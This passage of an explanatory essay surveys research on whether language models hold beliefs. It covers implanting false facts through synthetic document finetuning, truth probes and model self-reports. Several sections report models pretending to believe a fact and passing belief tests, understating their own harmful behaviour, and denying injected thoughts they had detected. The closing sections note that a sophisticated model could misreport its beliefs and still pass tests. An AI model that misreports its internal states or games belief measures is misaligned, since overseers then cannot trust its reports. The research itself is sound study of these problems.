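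A single number also can't show how beliefs about different things are connected. Suppose a model is 50% confident that Jamie is a werewolf and 50% confident that Casey is. It might think that they are either both werewolves or both innocent, that exactly one of them is a werewolf, or that their roles are unrelated. If it learned that Jamie was a werewolf, its confidence about Casey should rise to 100%, fall to 0% or stay at 50%, depending on which of these it believed. Yet the model could give the same sixteen answers about Jamie, and the same sixteen about Casey, in all three cases.

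For the same reason, we can't use this method to determine whether a model has connected "London" with "Londres". Whether or not it has, the model might be 90% confident under each name that the city is a port, and act consistently on both beliefs. To find out, we could give it evidence that London's port had closed and test whether it became less confident that Londres is a port.

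## How far a newly trained belief spreads through a model

Researchers can also change one of a model's beliefs through training and see which others change with it. They teach the model something false that it is unlikely to have learned anywhere else, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. If the retrained model then budgets for more oven repairs than the original did, the new training is probably the reason.

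We know what the experimenters taught the model, but the model may not have learned it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether the training worked requires much the same tests as checking for any other belief.

### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three methods of implanting false facts, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. For each false fact, they began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. The description settled questions that the fact alone left open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity worked differently.

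*Prompting* leaves the weights unchanged. Claude wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact, and the researchers used whichever worked best.

*Direct editing* changes the weights in a chosen place. The researchers used AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer where a model stores a fact and alters the weights there so that the same subject leads to a new answer. AlphaEdit works on short statements, so they had to break each description into many single sentences.

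*Synthetic document finetuning* is closer to how a model originally learns. Another model writes documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all assume the fact is true. Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents for each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that Llama wouldn't keep bringing up the fact.

They chose 24 facts in four grades of plausibility. The cutoff in the table is the date when the model's original training text ends.

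| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days |

### Using the fact in other tasks

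The researchers first tested whether the model used an implanted fact without being asked about it. In the cake example, they asked it for code to run a smart oven, advice on temperature safety in commercial kitchens, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The maintenance estimate depends on the fact only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Claude judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

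After either prompting or synthetic document finetuning, the model usually relied on the implanted fact in practical tasks, unless the fact was egregiously false. It also used the fact when reasoning about less directly related questions. For example, the false law of gravity affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

Direct editing mostly failed this test. One of the subtle facts was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios. When the researchers asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the model trained on synthetic documents answered yes and cited the fictional research. The directly edited model gave conventional arguments for both sides and never mentioned the research.

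Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. Greater variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased the model's use of the fact in other tasks. Two models could therefore give the same answer about how hot an oven should be, while only one used that temperature to estimate a bakery's costs. Their states would have the same content but different functional coordination, and the difference would be due to the variety of the documents. A lack of variety may also help explain the reversal curse, since those experiments often present a fact in only one form.

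The implanted facts also transferred across languages. The documents were all in English, but Llama gave the false answer just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. By contrast, the small models that Gaber and colleagues trained from scratch transferred almost nothing between English and Arabic. Llama had already learned several languages before it saw the documents, so it may have attached the new facts to connections it already had.

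### Resistance to challenge

A model might use a fact widely and still give it up as soon as someone questions it. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In other tests, they asked it to find the errors in a text containing the implanted fact, or had Claude argue against the fact over four turns.

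The prompted model often abandoned the implanted claim, but the model trained on synthetic documents usually kept it unless it was egregiously false. In August 2022, for example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state's constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. They then showed each model its own answer, said that another model with false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. The prompted model replied that the amendment had failed. The model trained on documents quibbled about whether a resulting ban was still blocked, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

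Longer reasoning made little difference. In tests, Qwen3-32B changed position partway through its written reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one case, its reasoning mentioned 350°F as common advice for cakes, but it still chose 450°F.

Resistance is an imperfect measure of belief, because a reasonable believer changes its mind when given good evidence. When the researchers supplied a web search result describing the true version of events, the trained models asserted the implanted facts much less often. But a search result describing the *false* version shifted the original model toward that version by a comparable amount, even though it had no other reason to accept it. The trained models' shift may therefore reflect how much they defer to their context rather than how firmly they held the belief.

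### Similarity to genuine knowledge

Slocum and colleagues also trained an ordinary truth probe on the model's activations for 200 true and false statements unrelated to the implanted facts. After either prompting or synthetic document finetuning, the probe tended to classify the implanted fact as true and the fact it replaced as false, again except in the most egregious cases.

The prompted model also passed this test, so the probe can't be detecting a belief that would survive a challenge. It may be detecting an occurrent belief that lasts only while the prompt is in the context.

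In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether *any* linear probe could separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, and included 20 other facts in the test without implanting them. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the events set after the model's training cutoff and three of the five set before it. These events were the most plausible of the falsehoods.

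We can't conclude that the model disbelieved the falsehoods the probe detected. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe seems to have relied partly on whether a claim was presented as normal. So it may have picked up a trace of how the model learned a claim, even if the model treated the claim as true. A person can likewise remember being astonished by a piece of news without doubting it.

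### The inverse-cube law

According to Newton's law, the gravitational force between two masses is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *r* is the distance between them. The false version replaces *r*² with *r*³, so doubling the distance divides the force by eight instead of four. The model trained on the false version used it when solving physics problems. But when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it could identify the law as false.

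One explanation is that the model had a single weak belief. Suppose it is 60% confident in the inverse-cube law and 90% confident that everything else in the text is true. In a physics problem it should use the inverse-cube law, which it considers more likely than not. But a request to identify what is false implies that the text contains a mistake. If we treat the claims as independent, the model's confidence should now be

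Pr(inverse-cube law | the text contains a mistake) = (0.6 × 0.1)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.13

So it should reject the law. If it had started out 99% confident, the same calculation would leave it about 91% confident, and it should look for the mistake elsewhere in the text, much as the model did with Kansas. A single degree of belief can therefore produce both answers about gravity without inconsistency.

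Another explanation is that the model had two uncoordinated states. Its original training produced a state representing the inverse-square law, and the synthetic documents added one representing the inverse-cube law. Physics problems activated the newer state, and requests for criticism activated the older one. These states have different contents, so even someone who distinguishes beliefs by content alone would count two. But the content view leaves out the two states' failure to interact, although they represent incompatible answers to the same question.

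Some evidence fits this second explanation. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama to rate how plausible each of the 24 facts was. These ratings correlated at only 0.18 with how often the trained model gave the false answer to an open question, but at 0.73 with how often it kept that answer when asked to criticise it. This suggests that the model draws on its earlier knowledge when it criticises an answer. However, a second measure of plausibility, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions, predicted both results about equally well, with correlations of 0.63. Implausible facts could also be more vulnerable to criticism because the trained model believes them only weakly.

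The model may also have believed the inverse-square law throughout and merely learned to pretend otherwise, answering physics problems to match the documents. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how hard this is to rule out. When its author instructed Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly, the model scored 100% on four tests that earlier researchers had used to measure belief.

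For the more plausible facts, though, Slocum and colleagues found that training on their synthetic documents had different effects from pretence. When a false answer would cause real harm, a model told to pretend was much less likely to give one than a model trained on the documents. They also trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend a fact was true, and it stopped asserting the fact once they removed the instructions. By contrast, warning in every synthetic document that its contents were false did little to stop the model from accepting them, unless the fact was egregious.

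So performance poorly explains how the model treats plausible facts, but it might still explain the gravity case. We could investigate further by changing the information and the task separately. Suppose we tell the model that a text stating the inverse-cube law contains a mistake, and then give it a physics problem without asking for any criticism. If it has one weak belief, it should switch to the inverse-square law, because the same information still undermines the belief. If it has two states that different tasks activate, it may keep using the inverse-cube law. We could also give it a problem in which lives depend on the right answer. If it switched only then, that would suggest a performance.

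*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that whether a belief varies with context probably depends mostly on its content rather than on how the model acquired it. If so, beliefs from a model's ordinary training might also vary with context, but this would be harder to notice because nobody would know which sentences had produced each belief.

### Effects on unrelated beliefs

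An implanted fact can also spread too far. Models taught such a fact, for example a false account of how the drug Relyvrio was approved, sometimes mentioned it when answering questions that had little to do with it. This was before the researchers added ordinary web pages and other precautions to the training.

Other side effects are less obvious. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on false facts made true and false statements in general harder to separate with a linear probe. Sutradhar and Roger asked 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact, whether various things were real. They had made up some of these things, such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.8% probability of being real, while the trained models gave them 34%. All the models were about 95% confident that the real things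 were real.

Someone who is misinformed about gravity doesn't usually become more willing to believe in imaginary minerals. If a trained model does, part of what looks like a new belief may be a more general tendency to accept unfamiliar claims. To tell these apart, experimenters need to test the model on falsehoods they didn't implant as well as on the one they did.

### Believing facts in a prompt

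Synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for each fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model that would believe whatever they put in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents that assumed many false facts, with a marked statement of the assumed fact before each document. They tested the model with marked statements it had never seen, for example that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas.

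A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning, even in its written reasoning, that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and rose by about ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of facts, reaching 86% at 10,000.

Training had changed how the model treated any statement in the marked part of the prompt, but it had not stored the new facts in the weights. In effect, the belief-like state got its content from the prompt and much of its functional role from training. The same sentence played a very different role in the original model, which is a further reason to distinguish content from functional role.

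But a marked fact still did not play quite the same role as a belief learned from documents. When working out consequences and making rough estimates, the model often used a marked fact about as readily as a model trained on that fact. It was less likely than the trained model, though, to maintain the false fact when a question assumed the true one. In another test, a user objected twice that reliable sources contradicted the model. The model kept the false fact in 47% of these conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

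The method may also work less well on more capable models. A 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen acted on about 90% of the marked facts, but it usually cited the prompt as its source. It met the full standard for belief at most 20% of the time.

### Looking for signs of disbelief

Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activations dispose it to say. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count in the middle layers just after each model read a marked fact.

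| Model | Fact in the prompt | Words for falsity in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on one false fact | The fact it learned | 0.006 |
| Trained on one false fact | A false fact that a different model learned | 0.324 |
| Trained on many marked facts | False, not seen in training | 0.013 |
| Trained on many marked facts | True | 0.010 |

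The original model showed signs of representing a false fact as false, but the model trained on many marked facts showed almost none. This is evidence against the suggestion that the trained model still represented these facts as false while responding as if they were true.

When Sutradhar and Roger put a set of false statements in the prompt without the special marking, the lens found about 0.3 words for falsity in the trained models, compared with close to zero when they marked the same statements. This drop is some evidence that the models positively accepted the marked statements, but the marking might only have stopped the models from checking them. The lens reading also failed to predict which facts the model would keep when a user objected, with a correlation of 0.03.

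### Training on the measure

Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely. They rewarded the model when it acted on a marked fact and didn't mention the marking or the prompt. Afterwards, the model cited the prompt less often, and it maintained a false fact through both objections in 55% of conversations, up from 47%.

The training rewarded almost exactly the behaviour used to measure belief. Before this training, a model that stated a marked fact without citing the prompt gave some evidence that it was treating the fact as its own knowledge. Afterwards, it may simply have learned not to mention the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the belief rate could therefore rise without any change in the state it was supposed to measure.

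Their unsuccessful attempts show how this can happen. In one, the model reached a belief rate of 100% after it had almost stopped writing reasoning, so there was little reasoning in which it could cite the prompt. In an early version of the training, they judged that 17% of the rewarded responses did not show genuine belief.

Tests that the training didn't directly reward are more informative. The model also cited the prompt less in kinds of task that the reinforcement learning hadn't included, and the lens still found few words for falsity. Under objection, the model now more often gave up the marked facts that produced more of these words, with a correlation of −0.37. This suggests that the lens was measuring something relevant to belief. But the lens detects what a model is disposed to say, and training gave no reward for responses that rejected a marked fact. Training could therefore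 have made words like "false" less likely to appear in the lens without making the model believe the facts more strongly.

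## Whether a model's reports track what it has learned

We could ask a model what it believes instead of inferring its beliefs from what it does. A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own beliefs, dispositions or internal states. "I'm sure about that" and "I tend to take risks" are self-reports, but "Bakers bake cakes at 350°F" is not, because it is about baking. Reliable self-reports would save a lot of work, since a truth probe needs someone to supply the statement to be tested, and behavioural tests cover only a few of the situations in which a model will be used.

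### Three questions about a self-report

Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and correctly says that she has a fever. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) uses a case like this to show that a report can be accurate, and can depend on the state it describes, without drawing on any special knowledge, since anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. By contrast, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that people know whether they are hungry without observing themselves, while others have to go by their faces, their words or physiological measurements. Philosophers call this asymmetry *privileged access*.

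We can therefore ask three things about a self-report, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

| Question | Experiment | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report accurate? | Measure the state or behaviour independently and compare | The model may have guessed from general knowledge |
| Did the reported state cause it? | Change the state and ask again | The model may have inferred the state from its own output |
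| Does the model know more about itself than an outsider with the same evidence? | Give the same evidence to another model | The two models may differ in other ways |

For example, a model may accurately describe itself as a transformer only because its developers trained it to.

A model's *sampling temperature* is a setting that controls how often the program picks a less likely token. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from that sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection if the temperature had helped cause the answer. Song and colleagues repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models, but asked for either a factual sentence or a crazy one. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the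 real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition. A process counts as introspection only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with a copy of the weights and unlimited time could work out anything the model could.

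### Dispositions that training put there

If experimenters train a disposition into a model, they know what an accurate report of it would be. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, but never described the behaviour. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) says these models could then describe their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although nothing in the context revealed them. One such report was "The code I write is insecure".

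The reports were accurate, but their cause is less clear. Training a model to take risks may also have trained it to describe itself as risk-seeking, without the description depending on the risk-taking. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises another possibility, that the original training text already associated unsafe code with reports of writing dangerous code. Learning to produce the code would then make the description more likely too.

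*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) shows that a small change to a model's weights can produce self-awareness of the kind Betley and colleagues described. The experimenters used a rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a table of weights. For a table with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, that means adjusting two thousand numbers instead of a million. A single steering vector could reproduce the full behavioural effect. The representations involved were specific to each domain, which counts against a general mechanism for noticing what training has changed.

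Plunkett and colleagues tested more detailed reports. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo. For each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, they drew a random importance score ω between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher total

ω₁*o*₁ + ω₂*o*₂ + … + ω₅*o*₅

where each *o* is the option's value on one attribute. Suppose Macbeth's scores are −60 for ceiling height and 20 for floor area, and two condos differ only in these. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 gets −54 + 10 = −44, and one with values of 0.2 and 0.4 gets −12 + 8 = −4. Macbeth takes the second, which has lower ceilings.

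The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the scores. They then estimated from new choices which scores the models were using, and asked the models in separate contexts how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported scores correlated with the scores in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before this training, the correlations for the same models were 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge about condos can't explain the result.

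Training on correct reports for half the characters improved the models' reports about the other half, which reached correlations of 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't trained, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o. The highest correlation found in people on comparable tasks is about 0.80.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. They didn't have a second model infer the scores from the same 50 choices, so their experiment tests whether the reports were accurate but not whether the models had privileged access. The model was also reporting what it would choose as Macbeth, so it may simply have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and used this both to choose and to report.

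### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of privileged access. The researchers asked a model about an answer it hadn't yet given, such as what the answer's second letter would be or whether the answer would favour the more wealth-seeking option. Models were poor at this without training, so the researchers trained each one on facts about its own answers. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and compared the two on new kinds of question.

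Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o also predicted its own answers more accurately (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%). More examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

Binder and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's self-predictions depended on its current behaviour by training it further on answers from a Claude model. The training changed how GPT-4o answered but included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

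One suggestion is that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the property in question. This would explain why the models did no better than guessing the most common result when they predicted properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Models also had no advantage in predicting whether they themselves would change an answer under pressure. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

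An objection to this design is that two models can differ in many ways. If GPT-4o and Llama have different habits, each may find its own easier to learn. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore compared models that were nearly identical, including some that differed only in the random numbers they started from. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The *direct* measure is

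log Pr(first sentence) − log Pr(second sentence)

The *prompted* measure compares the probabilities of a model's possible answers when it is asked which sentence is better English. If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge of grammar, its prompted answers should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a near-identical model.

The more similar two models were, the better one's prompted answers predicted the other's direct preferences, but a model's answers had no further advantage in predicting its own preferences. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, had the same result, even for strings of random words, which have no right answer that could make all the models agree.

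The two measures also agreed surprisingly little within a single model. Both were mostly accurate, but their agreement beyond chance was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For example, two measures that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of the sentences if their errors were unrelated, and on only 86.5% with a score of 0.25. Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about grammar differs from the knowledge it uses to produce sentences.

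Their models had no training in self-prediction, whereas Binder and colleagues' models were trained on 30,000 examples of it. Both results could hold if models can learn a limited form of self-prediction but don't have it without training.

### Tendencies across many situations

A disposition such as honesty or caution shows only across many of a model's answers. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can report such dispositions. They used nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and ran three of them both with and without written reasoning. In nine sets of behavioural tests, they measured how often each model behaved in a particular way under different conditions. For example, they measured how often it abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each of many academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict these rates.

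They asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and collected predictions from other sources. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Evidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | 0.16 |
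| The model, about itself | Its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model acting as analyst | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' average behaviour | No answers from the model being predicted | 0.53 |

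Extra evidence helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. A model's predictions from the exact questions fitted its own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.25).

This would be unremarkable if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing special for a model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to a model as

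1 − (*r*/*c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. It ranged from about 0.04 for accuracy on academic questions to about 0.97 for following policies in long tasks with tools. So on some tests there was plenty to know. After they controlled for other models' average behaviour, a small correlation of 0.12 did remain when models saw the exact questions, but some of that could come from reading the questions well.

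Asking a model about itself did clearly lower its answers about harmful behaviour, with self-reports from a description averaging 15 percentage points below the same model's answers about AI agents in general. On one set of tests, the models gave graded answers about agents in general but a flat no when asked whether they or any other named model would misbehave.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that fits the distinction between occurrent and dispositional beliefs. A model computes its next answer in its activations as it responds, so training can teach it to report on that answer. No single computation represents how often it gives in to users, because that rate depends on how the weights respond across many contexts. On this account, training could only add a separate record of the rate for the model to look up. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models'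 own behaviour, the models did learn narrow self-predictions. But the training also changed the behaviour, so a model's self-description might be accurate only for how it acted before the training.

### Planting a thought

An experimenter can test whether an occurrent state causes a report by inducing that state in the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told a Claude model that he might inject a thought, added a steering vector for a concept such as "dust" to the model's activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

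The yes-or-no question matters because an injection might simply make a model more likely to say a word such as "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model could then begin "I am thinking about" and produce "love" without having registered anything about its state before reaching that word. To say first that it notices an injected thought, the model needs some internal sign that something is unusual. Lindsey therefore counted a response as a success only if the model reported the injection before naming the concept.

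Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models in public use claimed to detect one. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agreeable. Sometimes it denied noticing anything but still mentioned the concept. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it added that the ocean remained calm. Several newer Claude models have been released since, so the rates may have changed.

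In another experiment, Lindsey wrote the out-of-place word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added a "bread" vector to the model's activations before that word, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The model's answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state, but its claim of intent was false, because Lindsey had written the word in both cases.

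*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how open models, mostly Gemma 3 27B, detect injected concepts. Features in the layers soon after an injection respond to unusual activations and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers, so a model can detect an injected concept without being able to identify it.

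Gemma could tell real injections from none only after training that compares better and worse answers. Before that training, it claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been injected. The trained model was more reliable but reluctant to report. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

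Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found similar underreporting in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied that a concept had been injected earlier in its context, although its intermediate layers showed clear signs of detection that faded towards the output. After it was given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

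So a model's denial is weak evidence that it has registered nothing. These experiments also come closest to showing privileged access, because nothing in the text would let an outsider guess the concept before the model names it. An outsider could still read the concept from the activations, so whether this counts as privileged access on Song and colleagues' definition depends on how much computation that would take.

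### Stated confidence and action

Most of the beliefs we want to know about concern the world, not injected words. When a model says it is 30% confident that a patient is ill, we can check whether it acts accordingly. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Arka Pal and colleagues asked whether models bet in the direction their stated beliefs imply, and concluded that models' confidence doesn't align with their actions.

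Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test that doesn't assume we know the model's preferences. If a stated probability includes all the model's information about a patient, then learning its decision as well shouldn't improve our prediction of whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having an illness, and 30 of them have it, so its estimate is calibrated. It then diagnoses the illness in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 are ill (50%), compared with 10 of the other 60 (17%), the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

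They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In each task, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. When the model's decision was used along with its stated probability to predict who was ill, the error fell by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5–6% for the others.

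A stated belief should also guide action, so as the stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift towards choices that make more sense if the patient is ill. Its choices clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly violated this rule in one.

Yamin and colleagues checked separately whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If half of a group of patients exercise, and a model gives a probability of 10% for those who do and 20% for those who don't, it should give 15% for a patient from the group whose exercise habits are unspecified. Models often broke this rule, and those whose decisions matched their stated beliefs weren't necessarily better at following it.

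When a model's report and decision disagree, the report may still be accurate. Yamin and colleagues asked for the report and the decision in separate contexts, and a model that reasons about the same case twice can reach different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder measured this by having two models reason about each case several times and sampling several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. A judgment usually predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A fair test of a stated belief should therefore take the report and the decision from the same point in the same run.

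Agreement has its limits too. As Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass their tests.

### One state or two?

Suppose a model says "I believe that London is a port". Suppose also that the report is accurate, that the state it describes caused it, and that no outsider could have found this out as easily. We still can't tell how many such states the model has, because the report gives only the content of the belief, and two uncoordinated states can have the same content. Asking again in French about Londres would give the same result whether the model had one state or two, as would using a truth probe.

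We could instead ask the model about the connection: "If you learned that London's port had closed, would you still say that Londres is a port?" The answer is a self-report about coordination, so the same three questions apply. We could check its accuracy by giving the model the news in English in a new context and asking about Londres in French, without letting it reason in writing. We could check its cause by using training to strengthen or weaken the link between the names and seeing whether the prediction changes. We could check for privileged access by asking another model to predict the first one's response. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that most models would say they'd revise both answers, because that is what a sensible assistant would do. The model's actual response to the news is better evidence than its prediction.

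Experimenters could also retract an identity that a model has learned, as in Gray's example of Brown, who was told that Dylan wasn't Zimmerman after all. They could teach the model invented facts about one person under two names, then tell it that the names belong to two people. If the model can sort the facts by name, it has probably kept two sets of states. If it can't, it may have merged them, or it may have forgotten which name each fact came with.

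The model may also have one state that guides its actions and another that produces its reports. The low agreement between prompted and direct measures of grammar suggests this, as does the idea that training adds a separate record of a disposition. To test it, we could train the model on new choices in which Macbeth prefers high ceilings, without mentioning his preferences, and ask again how much he cares about ceiling height. We could also train only the reports and see whether the choices change. If training either one also changed the other, we would have good reason to count one state. If only the trained one changed, there would be two states, even though the choices and reports had agreed until then.

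Existing results only partly settle whether a model's reports track what it has learned. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's answers, its self-predictions partly followed. Blandfort and Pawar tested the reverse, and their models behaved differently after training on self-descriptions. But further training of any kind can alter behaviour, so these models need to be compared with one given the same amount of training on unrelated reports. Smolin and Wilder could predict a strong model's decisions from its judgments using a single number, as we'd expect if both came from one state. But two states formed from the same case description would match just as well until new evidence reached only one of them.

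## Where the comparison with human believers holds and fails

Language models can answer the same question differently depending on the name, the language or the task. People are inconsistent too, and some philosophers have built a theory of human belief around their inconsistencies. So inconsistent answers alone may not show that models lack beliefs of the kind people have.

### One person, several maps

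Egan, in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes Lucille, who knows the film *The Sound of Music*. She hesitates and says she doesn't know when asked for the name of the youngest von Trapp child, but says yes, of course, when asked whether it is Gretl. Both answers depend on the same information. If we say she is confident that the name is Gretl, we can't explain her first answer, and if we say she isn't, we can't explain her second.

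In another of Egan's examples, a power cut interrupts a film on television, so the viewer goes upstairs to check his email on the computer. When it won't turn on, he slaps his forehead. He knew that computers need electricity, but he didn't use this knowledge when deciding what to do.

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran east–west, that the railway ran north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis points across the street when someone on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, and along the tracks when someone asks him on the train. He acts on one consistent picture of Princeton in the street and on another on the train, and never as if he believed the contradiction. A single inconsistent set of beliefs therefore wouldn't explain his behavior.

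Egan adopts the philosopher Seth Yalcin's suggestion that belief is less like the single map of the traditional metaphor, which we steer by, than like an atlas, from which we choose different maps for different purposes. Each map is a *fragment*. To describe someone's beliefs, we have to list what is on each map and when they use it. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo do this with an *access table*, which pairs each condition, such as a type of question, with the information the person can access in it.

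A person can even act on two different sets of beliefs at once. Egan borrows the example of Ron, an expert chess player who wins his own game while sincerely giving his friends terrible advice.

Like Lucille, models sometimes recognise a fact that they couldn't recall. Like Ron, they can use one body of knowledge to produce sentences and another to answer questions about grammar. Llama used the inverse-cube law in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text. If such inconsistencies showed that a system had no beliefs, Lucille and Ron would have none either. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026) describes a talk about language models in which someone objected to the word "beliefs" and the speaker replied that it isn't clear that people's beliefs are consistent either.

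However, if this defence let us give a model a new fragment for every prompt, nothing the model did could count against its having beliefs. Elga and Rayo similarly warn that an access table with very specific conditions would list a person's dispositions without explaining them. We should therefore posit a fragment only if it also predicts behaviour that we didn't use to identify it. The strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested meet this standard fairly well, because a degree of belief inferred from some answers predicted other kinds of decision. Weaker models did much worse, so their inconsistencies are harder to excuse as fragmentation.

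### Fragments and uncoordinated thoughts

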